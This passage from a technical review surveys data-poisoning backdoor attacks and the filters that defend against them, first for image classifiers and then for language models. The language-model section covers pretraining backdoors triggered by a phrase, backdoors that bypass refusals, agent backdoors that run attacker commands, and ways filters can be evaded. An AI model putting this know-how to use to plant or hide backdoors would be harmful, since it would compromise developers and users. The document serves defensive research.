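A filter that works on one dataset can also fail on another. With ResNet-18 on GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned samples from Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch. After retraining, the attack success rates were 93.4% and 52.8%, almost the same as with no defence. With ResNet-20 on GTSRB, SPECTRE also missed all the poisoned samples from Blend, Dynamic and TaCT, which were not designed to evade it.

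Whether poisoned samples stand out also depends on the network's initial weights. Zhu and colleagues plotted how two ResNet-18 networks represented CIFAR-10 images poisoned with *BadNets*. In the network pretrained on ImageNet, the poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group, but in the one that started from random weights, they were mixed with the clean images. This seems to conflict with the silhouette score of 0.47 for the same attack, which also came from a network trained from scratch. The two results may come from different stages of training, since Zhu and colleagues found that after one epoch the main network still placed many poisoned images near their true classes.

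### Clean-label, sample-specific and source-specific poison

Some attacks undermine a filter's assumptions without specifically targeting latent separability. The table gives recall with ResNet-18 from the confusion-training study by Qi and colleagues. "Stripes" is a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern, and WaNet warps each image slightly.

| Attack and dataset | Spectral | Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
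|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripes, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Stripes, GTSRB | 61.2% | 80.2% | 64.3% | 39.1% | 100% |
| Dynamic, CIFAR-10 | 68.0% | 0% | 96.0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 94.8% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 54.0% | 0% | 93.1% | 0% | 99.6% |
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 25.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
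| TaCT, GTSRB | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |

**Clean-label poison** violates the assumption that a poisoned sample's content contradicts its label. A marked picture of a bird labelled "bird" has the features of a bird, so the network has less to override. *UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) says that spectral signatures and STRIP work only on mislabelled poison. The results here support this only in part. STRIP caught 100% of the label-consistent poison and 97.5% of the stripes on CIFAR-10, but only 51.6% of the stripes on GTSRB. The spectral filter caught 61.2% of the poison on GTSRB, but it also removed 49.8% of the clean images.

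UltraClean itself replaces separability with another assumption, that a trigger behaves like noise. It removes noise from each image in two different ways and adds up how much the network's predictions change:

$$s = \|v - v_1\|_1 + \|v - v_2\|_1,$$

where $v$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for the original image and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are those for the two cleaned-up versions. The filter then removes the images with the highest scores. Against mislabelled attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught an average of 97.8% of the poison, but it did so by removing 30% of the whole training set. A trigger that bends or rotates the image adds little noise, so this score may miss it.

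**Sample-specific poison**, such as Dynamic and WaNet, breaks the assumption that all poisoned samples share one visible pattern. On CIFAR-10, SentiNet, STRIP and the frequency filter each caught less than 7% of the WaNet poison. The four representation filters caught between 87% and 95%, probably because a network can learn a common internal signal for triggers that look different in each image. But the spectral filter discarded 48% of the clean images, and SPECTRE discarded 23%. On GTSRB, SPECTRE and clustering found no WaNet poison.

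**Source-specific poison** violates the assumption that the trigger works on any image. Against TaCT, the attack that led Tang and colleagues to design SCAn, STRIP's recall was 50.7% on CIFAR-10 and 35.9% on GTSRB. SCAn found none of the poison on CIFAR-10 and all of it on GTSRB, while SPECTRE did the reverse. Where either of these two filters failed, the attack still worked at least 98% of the time after retraining.

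Confusion training, which does not rely on latent separability, is the only filter in the table without a failure. But it used 2,000 clean images, and its developers ran the comparison themselves, although they set up the other filters according to the original papers and code.

### Poisoned labels in malware detection

Poison can also go unnoticed because it has no trigger. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies machine-learning malware detectors. Their developers often take training labels from antivirus software, which relies heavily on short, specific byte patterns. A small change to a file can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while barely changing the features the detector learns from. The detector trains on mislabeled near-copies of a file and later misclassifies the original. This is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, but it tests the same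 filters.

Yang and colleagues chose 60 target files, half malware and half harmless, and trained eight detectors on labels from 13 antivirus programs. When the training set included 100 altered copies of each target (3.7% of the set in total), the detectors misclassified an average of 92.1% of the targets. Their overall performance on clean files barely changed.

Five filters, including spectral signatures, SCAn and a loss-based filter, then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which would have been enough to remove all the poison if the ranking had been perfect. Average attack success after filtering was still between 82% and 87%, and an ensemble defence that trains separate models on parts of the data did no better. With labels from a single antivirus program, success fell from 97.9% to between 88% and 93%.

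The filters had larger effects than these averages on only a few detectors. The loss-based filter reduced attack success from 100% to 55% for a detector that treats files as images, and SCAn reduced it from 90% to 67% for one that analyses a program's structure as a graph.

The poisoned files are hard to separate from normal files because the two closely resemble each other in the detectors' features. The poisoned files also belong to 60 unrelated targets, so no common trigger shifts them all in one direction. The spectral filter needs poisoned samples to have both an unusual feature and a shared one, as mislabelled planes with a grey pixel do.

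However, the filters may still have removed most of the poison. Yang and colleagues report attack success after filtering but not recall, and the attack needed far fewer than 100 copies per target. Without a defence, it succeeded 56.3% of the time with 5 copies and 82.1% with 25. A filter that removed 75 of the 100 copies could therefore have left attack success at about 82%, which is the rate reported for the best filter.

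Near-copies do leave a different trace, their similarity to one another. Yang and colleagues recommend searching for groups of very similar files and limiting how many enter the training set or how much weight they get. They did not test this, and the limits would also affect legitimate families of similar programs.

### Replies from defenders

Since the adaptive attacks appeared, some defenders have looked for traces outside a single layer's representations. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, follow an input through all the layers of a network. A triggered plane starts out near other planes and ends up among the birds, whereas a real bird has less far to go. At each layer $l$, their method ranks all the reference samples by distance from the input $x$ and records the rank $K_l(x)$ of the nearest one from the predicted class. The total movement is

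$$\text{CTD}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} \big|K_{l+1}(x) - K_l(x)\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. Triggered inputs had higher totals than clean inputs of the target class in all the attacks that Mo and colleagues plotted. The detector itself uses the whole sequence of ranks. It gives more weight to layers that separate the predicted class well, and it compares each input only with clean samples of that class.

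The earlier version, TED, compared inputs with clean samples of every class, which made it easier for adaptive attacks to look normal. On CIFAR-10, the newer version raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.4% to 93.7% for Adap-Blend and from 79.3% to 92.9% for Adap-Patch. On GTSRB, it scored 96.7% for Adap-Blend and 98.0% for Adap-Patch.

TED-LaST screens inputs to a finished model, not training data. It needs 200 clean, labelled samples per class, or 8,600 for the 43 classes of GTSRB. Its F1 scores come from tests in which half of the inputs carried a trigger. The detector flags about 5% of clean inputs, so if one input in a thousand were triggered, it would flag about 50 clean inputs for each triggered one. If the method were applied to training data, it might also miss clean-label poisons. A poisoned bird image correctly labelled "bird" starts and ends near other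 bird images as it passes through the model's layers, so its path may not be unusually long.

Mo and colleagues tested two stronger attacks that combine three ways of hiding a backdoor, including making the same trigger lead to different target classes. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST's F1 scores against them were 91.0% and 87.9%. But both attacks were assembled from techniques in earlier work. An attacker who knew of TED-LaST would try to keep triggered inputs close to the target class at the layers TED-LaST weights most, which neither attack is designed to do.

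Trapping and Removing, a defence that Zhu and colleagues published in 2026, does not need to identify poisoned samples. It trains the network together with a much simpler side path, encourages the side path to learn the backdoor, and discards that path after training. The defender needs no clean samples and removes no data, but gets one protected model instead of a cleaned dataset.

Zhu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows of the side path. The obvious target for such an attacker is the assumption that a backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary content. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the side path may not learn a backdoor with a complex trigger early enough, and the main network can then learn it instead. To prevent this, they add further training terms that push the two paths apart. Attacks that force the network to combine the trigger with ordinary features also make it less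 likely that the backdoor is easier to learn.

Qi and colleagues went further than Mo and colleagues in one respect, by testing confusion training against two attacks chosen to contradict its central assumption. However, both attacks already existed, and neither was optimised against confusion training. Qi and colleagues call the method "an empirical defense without a certified guarantee" and expect that stronger adaptive attacks may follow.

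## Why every filter needs an assumption about the poison

The failures described so far had particular causes, such as too much poison or a trigger that blended in with its class. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that there is also a general cause, which is that a defender who knows nothing about the clean data or the attack cannot tell a planted trigger from a natural feature that happens to predict a label.

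### One dataset with two histories

Suppose 300 of the cat pictures in a training set show cats wearing hats, and hats are rare in the other classes. The pictures might have come from a website that ran a contest for cats in costume, or an attacker might have edited hats into 300 ordinary cat pictures and kept the label "cat". If the editing is good enough, the files could be exactly the same in both cases. A network trained on them learns the same link between hats and cats, and anyone can exploit it by adding a hat to a picture of a dog.

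A filter that sees only the files must treat both cases alike. If it removes the 300 pictures, it has made 300 mistakes in the innocent case. If it keeps them, it has missed all the poison in the malicious one. A better score does not help, because the scores are also the same. Bayes's rule shows what is missing. For a dataset $D$,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid D)}{P(\text{no attack} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{attack})}{P(D \mid \text{no attack})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}.$$

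The files alone do not determine any of the probabilities on the right, so the defender has to know or assume something about how people photograph cats and what attackers do.

Khaddaj and colleagues carried out the hat attack on ImageNet by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat pictures. Adding a hat to pictures from other classes then pushed the model's predictions towards "cat". They also found a trigger in the unmodified dataset, a small picture of a tennis ball, which makes models predict "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, antlers have a similar effect for "deer".

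Such natural triggers are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 of them in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. Existing scanners, built for planted backdoors, detected at most 65.

A model can also learn the same trigger from both natural and planted examples. In a face-recognition experiment from *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), sunglasses worked as a trigger 26.2% of the time before any poison was added, apparently because the target person already wore similar eyeglasses in some of the pictures. Adding 23 poisoned pictures, 10% of the target class, raised the rate to 61.5%. Filtering lowered it to 6.0%, well below the original rate, which suggests that the filter also removed some of the clean pictures.

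A filter that removes natural triggers as well as planted ones doesn't need to know their history, but it still needs knowledge from outside the dataset to decide which features a model *should* use. Natural triggers may be just as easy to exploit, so removing them is reasonable for features like hats, which have nothing to do with being a cat. But antlers are a good reason to call an animal a deer, and removing every deer with antlers would make the classifier worse.

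### A limit on universal detectors

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related result that holds even if the defender knows the clean distribution exactly. Their detector receives this distribution $P_0$ and $N$ training samples, and must decide whether a share of the samples came from another distribution $P_b$. Its error probability must stay below $\alpha$ for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance, a measure of difference that ranges from 0 to 1, is at least $1-\beta$.

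If infinitely many different samples are possible and $\beta > 0$, every detector does no better than a coin toss against some attack. If the number of possible samples is a finite $|\mathcal X|$, the detector needs roughly

$$N \ge \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this comes to more than $10^{3697}$ samples for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

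The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. Suppose clean samples are equally likely to be any of the $|\mathcal X|$ possibilities, while the attacker draws from a random fraction $\beta$ of them. Until a sample repeats, the samples from either source look like a list of unrelated items, and repeats are unlikely before $N$ reaches about $\sqrt{\beta|\mathcal X|}$.

Photographs have far more structure than this. The theorem's definition of an attack also includes any sufficiently different $P_b$, whether or not it would plant a working backdoor. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works against every attack, but not one that works well against realistic attacks on real images. Pichler and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that detectors must make specific assumptions about the data or the attacker.

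Older data can supply some of the missing knowledge. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) assume that a data source was once clean and test whether it has since been poisoned. They prove that an efficient test can do better than guessing, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In the cat example, an older copy of the dataset would show that the hats are new, but not whether they came from an attacker or a contest.

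### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, which connects their assumption to the attack's success. A feature $\phi$ is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". They measure a feature's strength using the margin, which is the model's raw score for a sample's given label minus its highest score for any other label. A poisoned sample carries the attacker's label, so a high margin on it means that the backdoor works.

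Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on samples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ *other* samples with that feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature at $k$ is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

In one demonstration, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. The margin on marked images rose steadily as more marked images entered the training set, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

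Now suppose there are $p$ poisoned samples and the defender trains on random subsets containing a share $\alpha$ of the data. The formal assumption is that, for some $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \ge s_\phi(\alpha p) + \delta$$

for every other feature $\phi$ carried by exactly $p$ samples.

The argument for this is that a model trained without poison has a low margin on triggered inputs and a backdoored model has a high one, so the margin must rise somewhere between $k=0$ and $k=p$. But the method measures the rise at $\alpha p$, and the margin may not rise there. Even if it does, the margin for a natural feature could rise more steeply.

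### How the algorithm finds the group

The method looks for samples that help a model fit one another.

1. Train many networks, each on a random half of the suspect data.
2. For each sample $z$, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from which samples were in the training half. The weight $W_{iz}$ estimates how much including sample $i$ raises the margin on $z$. Such a formula is called a datamodel.
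3. Search for the group $G$ of $p$ samples with the greatest estimated strength, where $n$ is the size of the dataset:
$$\hat s(G) = \frac1p \sum_{z\in G}\left[\frac1p\sum_{i\in G} W_{iz} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin G} W_{iz}\right].$$
4. Remove the samples that appear most often in the groups found, and retrain.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned set is the unique best group if the assumption holds with $\delta > 2pC\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the mean squared error of the linear formulas and $C$ is a constant.

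This condition is hard to meet because the definition lets any set of $p$ samples count as a feature, including the poisoned set with one image swapped for a clean one. If the poisoned images all support one another equally and no other weights matter, the swap reduces the strength by a fraction of only about $2/p$, or 0.4% for 500 images. The gap $\delta$ can be no larger than that, so guaranteed exact recovery needs extremely accurate weights. Finding *most* of the poison should be easier. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one could count only "valid" features, but the search would then need a way to identify valid groups.

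The guarantee also requires knowing $p$ and running an exact search, which is NP-hard in general. A commercial solver took several days even on a simplified version of the problem. The practical algorithm, which the guarantee does not cover, instead tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random groups and swaps samples in and out until no swap helps. A sample's score is the number of final groups that contain it, with each group of size $k$ weighted by $1/k$.

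Training takes a great deal of computation. Each experiment used 100,000 small networks, which took about a day to train on 16 graphics cards. Confusion training took two and a half hours on one card for the same dataset, though with a different network. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes methods of this kind as requiring too much computation to be practical even for moderately large models, because the number of training runs often grows with the size of the dataset.

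### Results on eight attacks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks. The attacks with mislabelled poison used two triggers. Trigger A in the table is a fixed pattern. Trigger B is a three-way trigger, with one of three marks on each poisoned training image and all three on each test image. "Distorted" clean-label attacks also make the image's ordinary content harder to classify. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to chance.

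| Attack and poison rate | AUROC of the score | Attack success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest-feature filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, trigger A, 1.5% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Mislabelled, trigger A, 5% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Mislabelled, trigger B, 1.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Mislabelled, trigger B, 5% | 80.2% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
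| Clean-label, distorted, 1.5% | 93.4% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, distorted, 5% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, undistorted, 5% | 91.1% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, undistorted, 10% | 95.5% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The paper defines the poison rate as a share of the whole training set. Under that definition, the last attack would mark every image in the target class, so the clean-label rates may be shares of that class instead.

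The strongest-feature filter was the only one of the three to keep every attack below 4%. Incompatibility clustering did slightly better on the first six attacks with far less computation, but much worse on the last two. Khaddaj and colleagues had expected incompatibility clustering to struggle with clean-label poison, because marked pictures of real birds can still help a network recognise birds.

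The removal budget was large, at 10% of the training set in seven tests and 20% in the eighth. When 750 images were poisoned, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images removed must have been clean. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

These experiments do not fully test the assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to compute how strongly the poison affected each image, and found that it affected poisoned images much more than clean ones. This shows that the poisoned images support one another, but not that every natural group is weaker. For trigger B, this calculation gave an AUROC of about 98%, while the actual search reached only 74% and 80%. Some natural groups may have been about as strong as the poison, or the search may have stopped at poor solutions.

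### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the search is likely to return the samples that carry that feature, and may use up the removal budget on them. Khaddaj and colleagues respond that such a feature would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to single out the planted trigger. This settles what their method should look for, but it doesn't help a defender whose attacker knows only the planted trigger.

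It also risks removing useful rare data. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each additional picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. By this measure, a small group of informative pictures looks very much like poison.

Splitting the poison among several triggers also undermines the assumption. Suppose there are $m$ equally strong triggers, each with its own $p/m$ images, and images with different triggers do not support one another. As one group, the poison is then only $1/m$ as strong as each part. The search can still find the parts, but none is uniquely the strongest, so the guarantee no longer applies.

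The filter stopped the three-way trigger at both poison rates, which is encouraging. Triggers can also affect one another. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) combined ten types and found that some coexisted, some overwrote others and some activated each other's backdoors. Mutual activation would make the poisoned images support one another, which might make them easier to find. But *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested influence functions, which use less computation to estimate how training samples affect predictions, and found that they identified poison well with one trigger but much less accurately as the number of triggers grew.

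An attacker who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with a weak backdoor. The argument that an effective attack must have a strong trigger barely applies to weak backdoors, although the filter did stop the weakest attack in the table, which succeeded 15.7% of the time without a defence.

A successful backdoor can also have almost no measured strength. With trigger A at 5%, random halves of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images. Adding more no longer changed the margin, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the attack succeeded 96% of the time. In the check with the true labels, the AUROC was 60.9%. Training on random 30% subsets, with about 750 poisoned images each, raised it to 99.3%. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes, each with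 its own set of training runs.

### When a problem admits a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask which learning problems allow a backdoor at all. They consider two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data. The learner picks a classifier that best fits the training data from a set $\mathcal H$, which contains a classifier $h^*$ that labels everything correctly. The attacker chooses a *patch*, which changes an input without changing its true label. The attacker then applies the patch to samples outside the target class and gives them the target label.

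A backdoor needs room in $\mathcal H$ for a second rule on top of the correct one. Manoj and Blum call this room the memorization capacity. It is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, nonempty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every way of assigning a label to each set, some classifier in $\mathcal H$

- gives every input in each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with $h^*$ on clean data with probability 1.

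For backdoors, the sets must be ones the attacker can produce by applying an allowed patch to all the inputs outside the target class.

A simple case has two input coordinates. Clean data always have $x_2 = 0$ and $|x_1| \le R$, and the correct label is the sign of $x_1$. The attacker sets $x_2 = 1$ on negative samples and labels them positive. The linear classifier

$$\hat h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x_1 + 2R\,x_2)$$

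is right on all the clean data and wrong on every patched negative sample. More generally, if clean data fill only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d - s$. When $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker does not even need to know the data.

If the capacity is at least 1, a backdoor exists. To succeed on a share $1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ of patched inputs with probability $1-\delta$, the attacker needs on the order of

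$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}$$

poisoned samples, where the VC dimension $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)$ measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. The amount of clean data does not appear in this expression, so the required poison *rate* can be arbitrarily small. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once.

If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed in Manoj and Blum's sense. The capacity is zero, for example, for linear classifiers through the origin when clean data fill a whole convex region. However, the proof rules out only attacks that work at every level of error, however small. If patched inputs make up 0.1% of clean data, a classifier could get all of them wrong and still be 99.9% accurate, which would be a useful backdoor in practice.

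### When filtering and robust learning are equivalent

Manoj and Blum also prove that, in a certain setting, filtering out poison is about as hard as learning a classifier that no allowed patch can fool. They measure the second goal with the robust loss, which counts a sample as an error if *any* allowed patch makes the classifier wrong:

$$\mathcal L(h, S) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\,\sup_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal F} \mathbf 1\{h(\text{patch}(x)) \ne y\}\right].$$

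The setting has the following conditions, in addition to those on the classes and $h^*$ above.

- The learner knows the set $\mathcal F$ of allowed patches, though not $h^*$ itself.
- The VC dimension $V$ of the robust loss is finite.
- There are at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}(V + \log(1/\delta))$ clean samples, with $\varepsilon \le 1/10$.

Filtering can make robust learning possible. Suppose at most a third of the training set is poisoned, a filter keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the clean samples, and some classifier has a robust loss of order $\varepsilon$ on everything the filter keeps. Then, with probability $1-\delta$, minimising the robust loss on the kept data gives a classifier whose robust loss on new data is also of order $\varepsilon$.

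A learning algorithm that tolerates poisoning can be used to build a filter. Suppose at most a share $\alpha \le 1/6$ of the dataset is poisoned, and the algorithm reaches a robust loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on new data with probability $1-\delta$, even when a share $2\alpha$ of its training data is poisoned. The filter first checks whether the robust loss on the full dataset is small, and if so keeps everything. Otherwise, it splits the data at random into halves, trains a classifier on each, and deletes the samples in each half that the other half's classifier gets wrong. With probability $1-7\delta$, minimising the robust loss on the data it keeps gives a loss of order $\varepsilon$ on new data.

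The equivalence is statistical, and it extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently. This is possible for some linear classifiers but may be intractable in other cases. Manoj and Blum add that their results do not automatically cover deep networks, because VC dimension does not explain how well such networks generalise. They also consider only mislabelled poison.

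This theory avoids the problem of the two histories because the learner knows $\mathcal F$. If $\mathcal F$ includes "add a hat", the learner knows in advance that a hat cannot turn a dog into a cat. A dog with a hat and the label "cat" then contradicts the clean examples of dogs. A trigger outside $\mathcal F$ creates no such contradiction.

Later theoretical work makes different assumptions. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker can install a trigger rule through the labels of poisoned data alone, a defender can reconstruct the rule from equally many labelled examples by repeating the attacker's training procedure. A filter could use the reconstructed rule to search the data, but defenders usually lack labelled examples of the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) assumes that the trigger is random. Under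 that assumption, defence is exactly as hard as learning if computation is unlimited. With limited computation, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for sets of functions rich enough to hide how they work.

### The assumptions side by side

Even filters that seem to assume very little depend on some assumptions. In developing SCR, Yang and colleagues suppose that the defender does not know the trigger, the type of attack, the poison rate, the target class or whether there is any poison. But they assume that there is only one target class and that the defender has a labelled clean reference set.

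The table lists an assumption behind each family of filters and an observation that would refute it. Many of these observations require samples known to be poisoned. A defender can create such samples by planting a test trigger in trusted data, but other triggers may behave differently.

| Filter | Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Poison is a minority that shifts its class's mean by more than natural variation | Test poison scores no higher than clean samples |
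| Activation clustering | Poison forms its own cluster, recognisable by size or a similar test | Both clusters contain poison, or clean classes split just as unevenly |
| SPECTRE | Most of the class is clean, with roughly Gaussian representations | Poison fills half the class, or clean samples form distinct subgroups |
| SCAn | Clean samples vary in the same way in every class, and few classes are poisoned | Trusted samples from two classes have clearly different covariances |
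| SCR | Clean references represent their class well, and there is one target class | New clean samples share a shift that the references cannot reproduce |
| Removing high-loss samples | The network learns clean samples before the trigger | Test poison has a low loss when scoring takes place |
| Removing low-loss samples | The network learns the trigger first | Test poison still has a high loss when scoring takes place |
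| BaDLoss | The loss on poison changes during training in an unusual way | Test poison follows the same path as clean references |
| Confusion training | The network can still fit the trigger after losing ordinary associations | Test poison becomes as hard to fit as clean data |
| Growing a trusted core | The first selections contain almost no poison | Test poison is among the first samples admitted |
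| Incompatibility clustering | Training on poison does not help with clean samples, or the reverse | Adding marked samples improves accuracy on clean ones |
| UltraClean | The trigger behaves like noise | Removing noise barely changes predictions on test poison |
| Strongest-feature filter | No natural feature with equal support is as strong as the trigger | A natural group is stronger, or an attack works with a strength near zero |
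| Filtering by robust loss | The defender knows a set of harmless changes that includes the trigger | An attack succeeds with a change outside the set |

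## Filtering data for language models and image-text models

Most of the filters described so far depend on an image classifier's fixed list of labels. They sort the training data by label and look for a suspicious group within each class. A language model instead learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and a backdoor can make it write gibberish, run a command on a user's computer or praise a politician. The defender then has no target class to search and no single label to compare with a sample's content. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such setting, in which defences built for classification did not apply and researchers had to look for new ones.

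Developers pretrain a language model on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example tasks and conversations. The usual first step of filtering is to train a scoring model on the suspect data. This takes at most a few hours on CIFAR-10, but on a pretraining corpus it can take as much compute as training the final model.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

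Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

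The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the 600-million-parameter model.

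A second experiment further trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Attack success varied with the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on rather than with the poison rate, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Putting many poisoned samples in the same training step raised the number needed for the attack to succeed, perhaps because the model needs several separate updates to learn the behaviour.

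Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface, the number of poisoned examples was again the most important factor.

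The number of poisoned samples needed is constant only for a particular attack. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of 91.4%. The hidden tool commands in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 examples, even when poison made up almost half of the data.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive later fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more complex behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor survived this training. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model and a rare string as the trigger, 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the corpus) made the agent run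 the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, a number that was ample for a backdoor that outputs gibberish, this fell to 1.4%.

### What this means for a filter set to a percentage

If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set holds about 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones make up about one in a million. A defender who expects 0.1% poison and removes 1.5 times that amount would discard 390,000 documents, or 1,560 for each poisoned one. If the defender knew the true rate, the same rule would remove only 375 documents, and the filter would have to rank all 250 poisoned documents among the 375 most suspicious to remove them.

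Doubling the amount of clean data halves the percentage of poisoned documents, but the attack works about as well as before. A sensible target for a filter is therefore the number of poisoned documents it leaves. Since 100 documents were too few for the gibberish attack, a filter that leaves no more than 100 should stop it. That requires removing 60% of the poisoned documents if the attacker planted 250, and 99% if the attacker planted 10,000.

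The spectral filter's theoretical guarantee requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations between clean and poisoned samples when 5% of a class is poisoned. In a corpus with no classes, where one document in a million is poisoned, the gap would have to be about 2,450 standard deviations. The filter has worked with smaller gaps than the theory requires, but there is no reason to expect it to work with so little poison.

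### GradSentry: scoring each example by its gradient

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a defender to examine every example with a full-sized model. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a one-shot filter for this stage. The filter scores each example by the update that training on it would make to the model's last layer, which converts internal activations into scores for the next token.

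1. Before fine-tuning, compute the gradient $G_i$ of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the last layer's weights. This is a matrix.
2. Keep one eighth of its rows and one eighth of its columns, and find the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$. They measure the size of the update along separate directions.
3. Convert them into shares $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_l \sigma_l$ and compute the normalised spectral entropy
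$$\bar H_i = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j.$$
4. Find the lowest point between the two main peaks in the distribution of scores, and remove every example above it. If there are not two clear peaks, use a threshold of 0.7.

The score is 0 if the whole update lies along one direction and 1 if it spreads evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model learns from them both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output.

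GradSentry avoids clustering because clustering needs enough samples to form reliable groups, it can fail when poisoned samples are either very rare or the majority, and comparing all pairs of samples takes much more computation as the dataset grows. GradSentry instead computes each sample's score separately, although it still uses the distribution of scores to choose a threshold.

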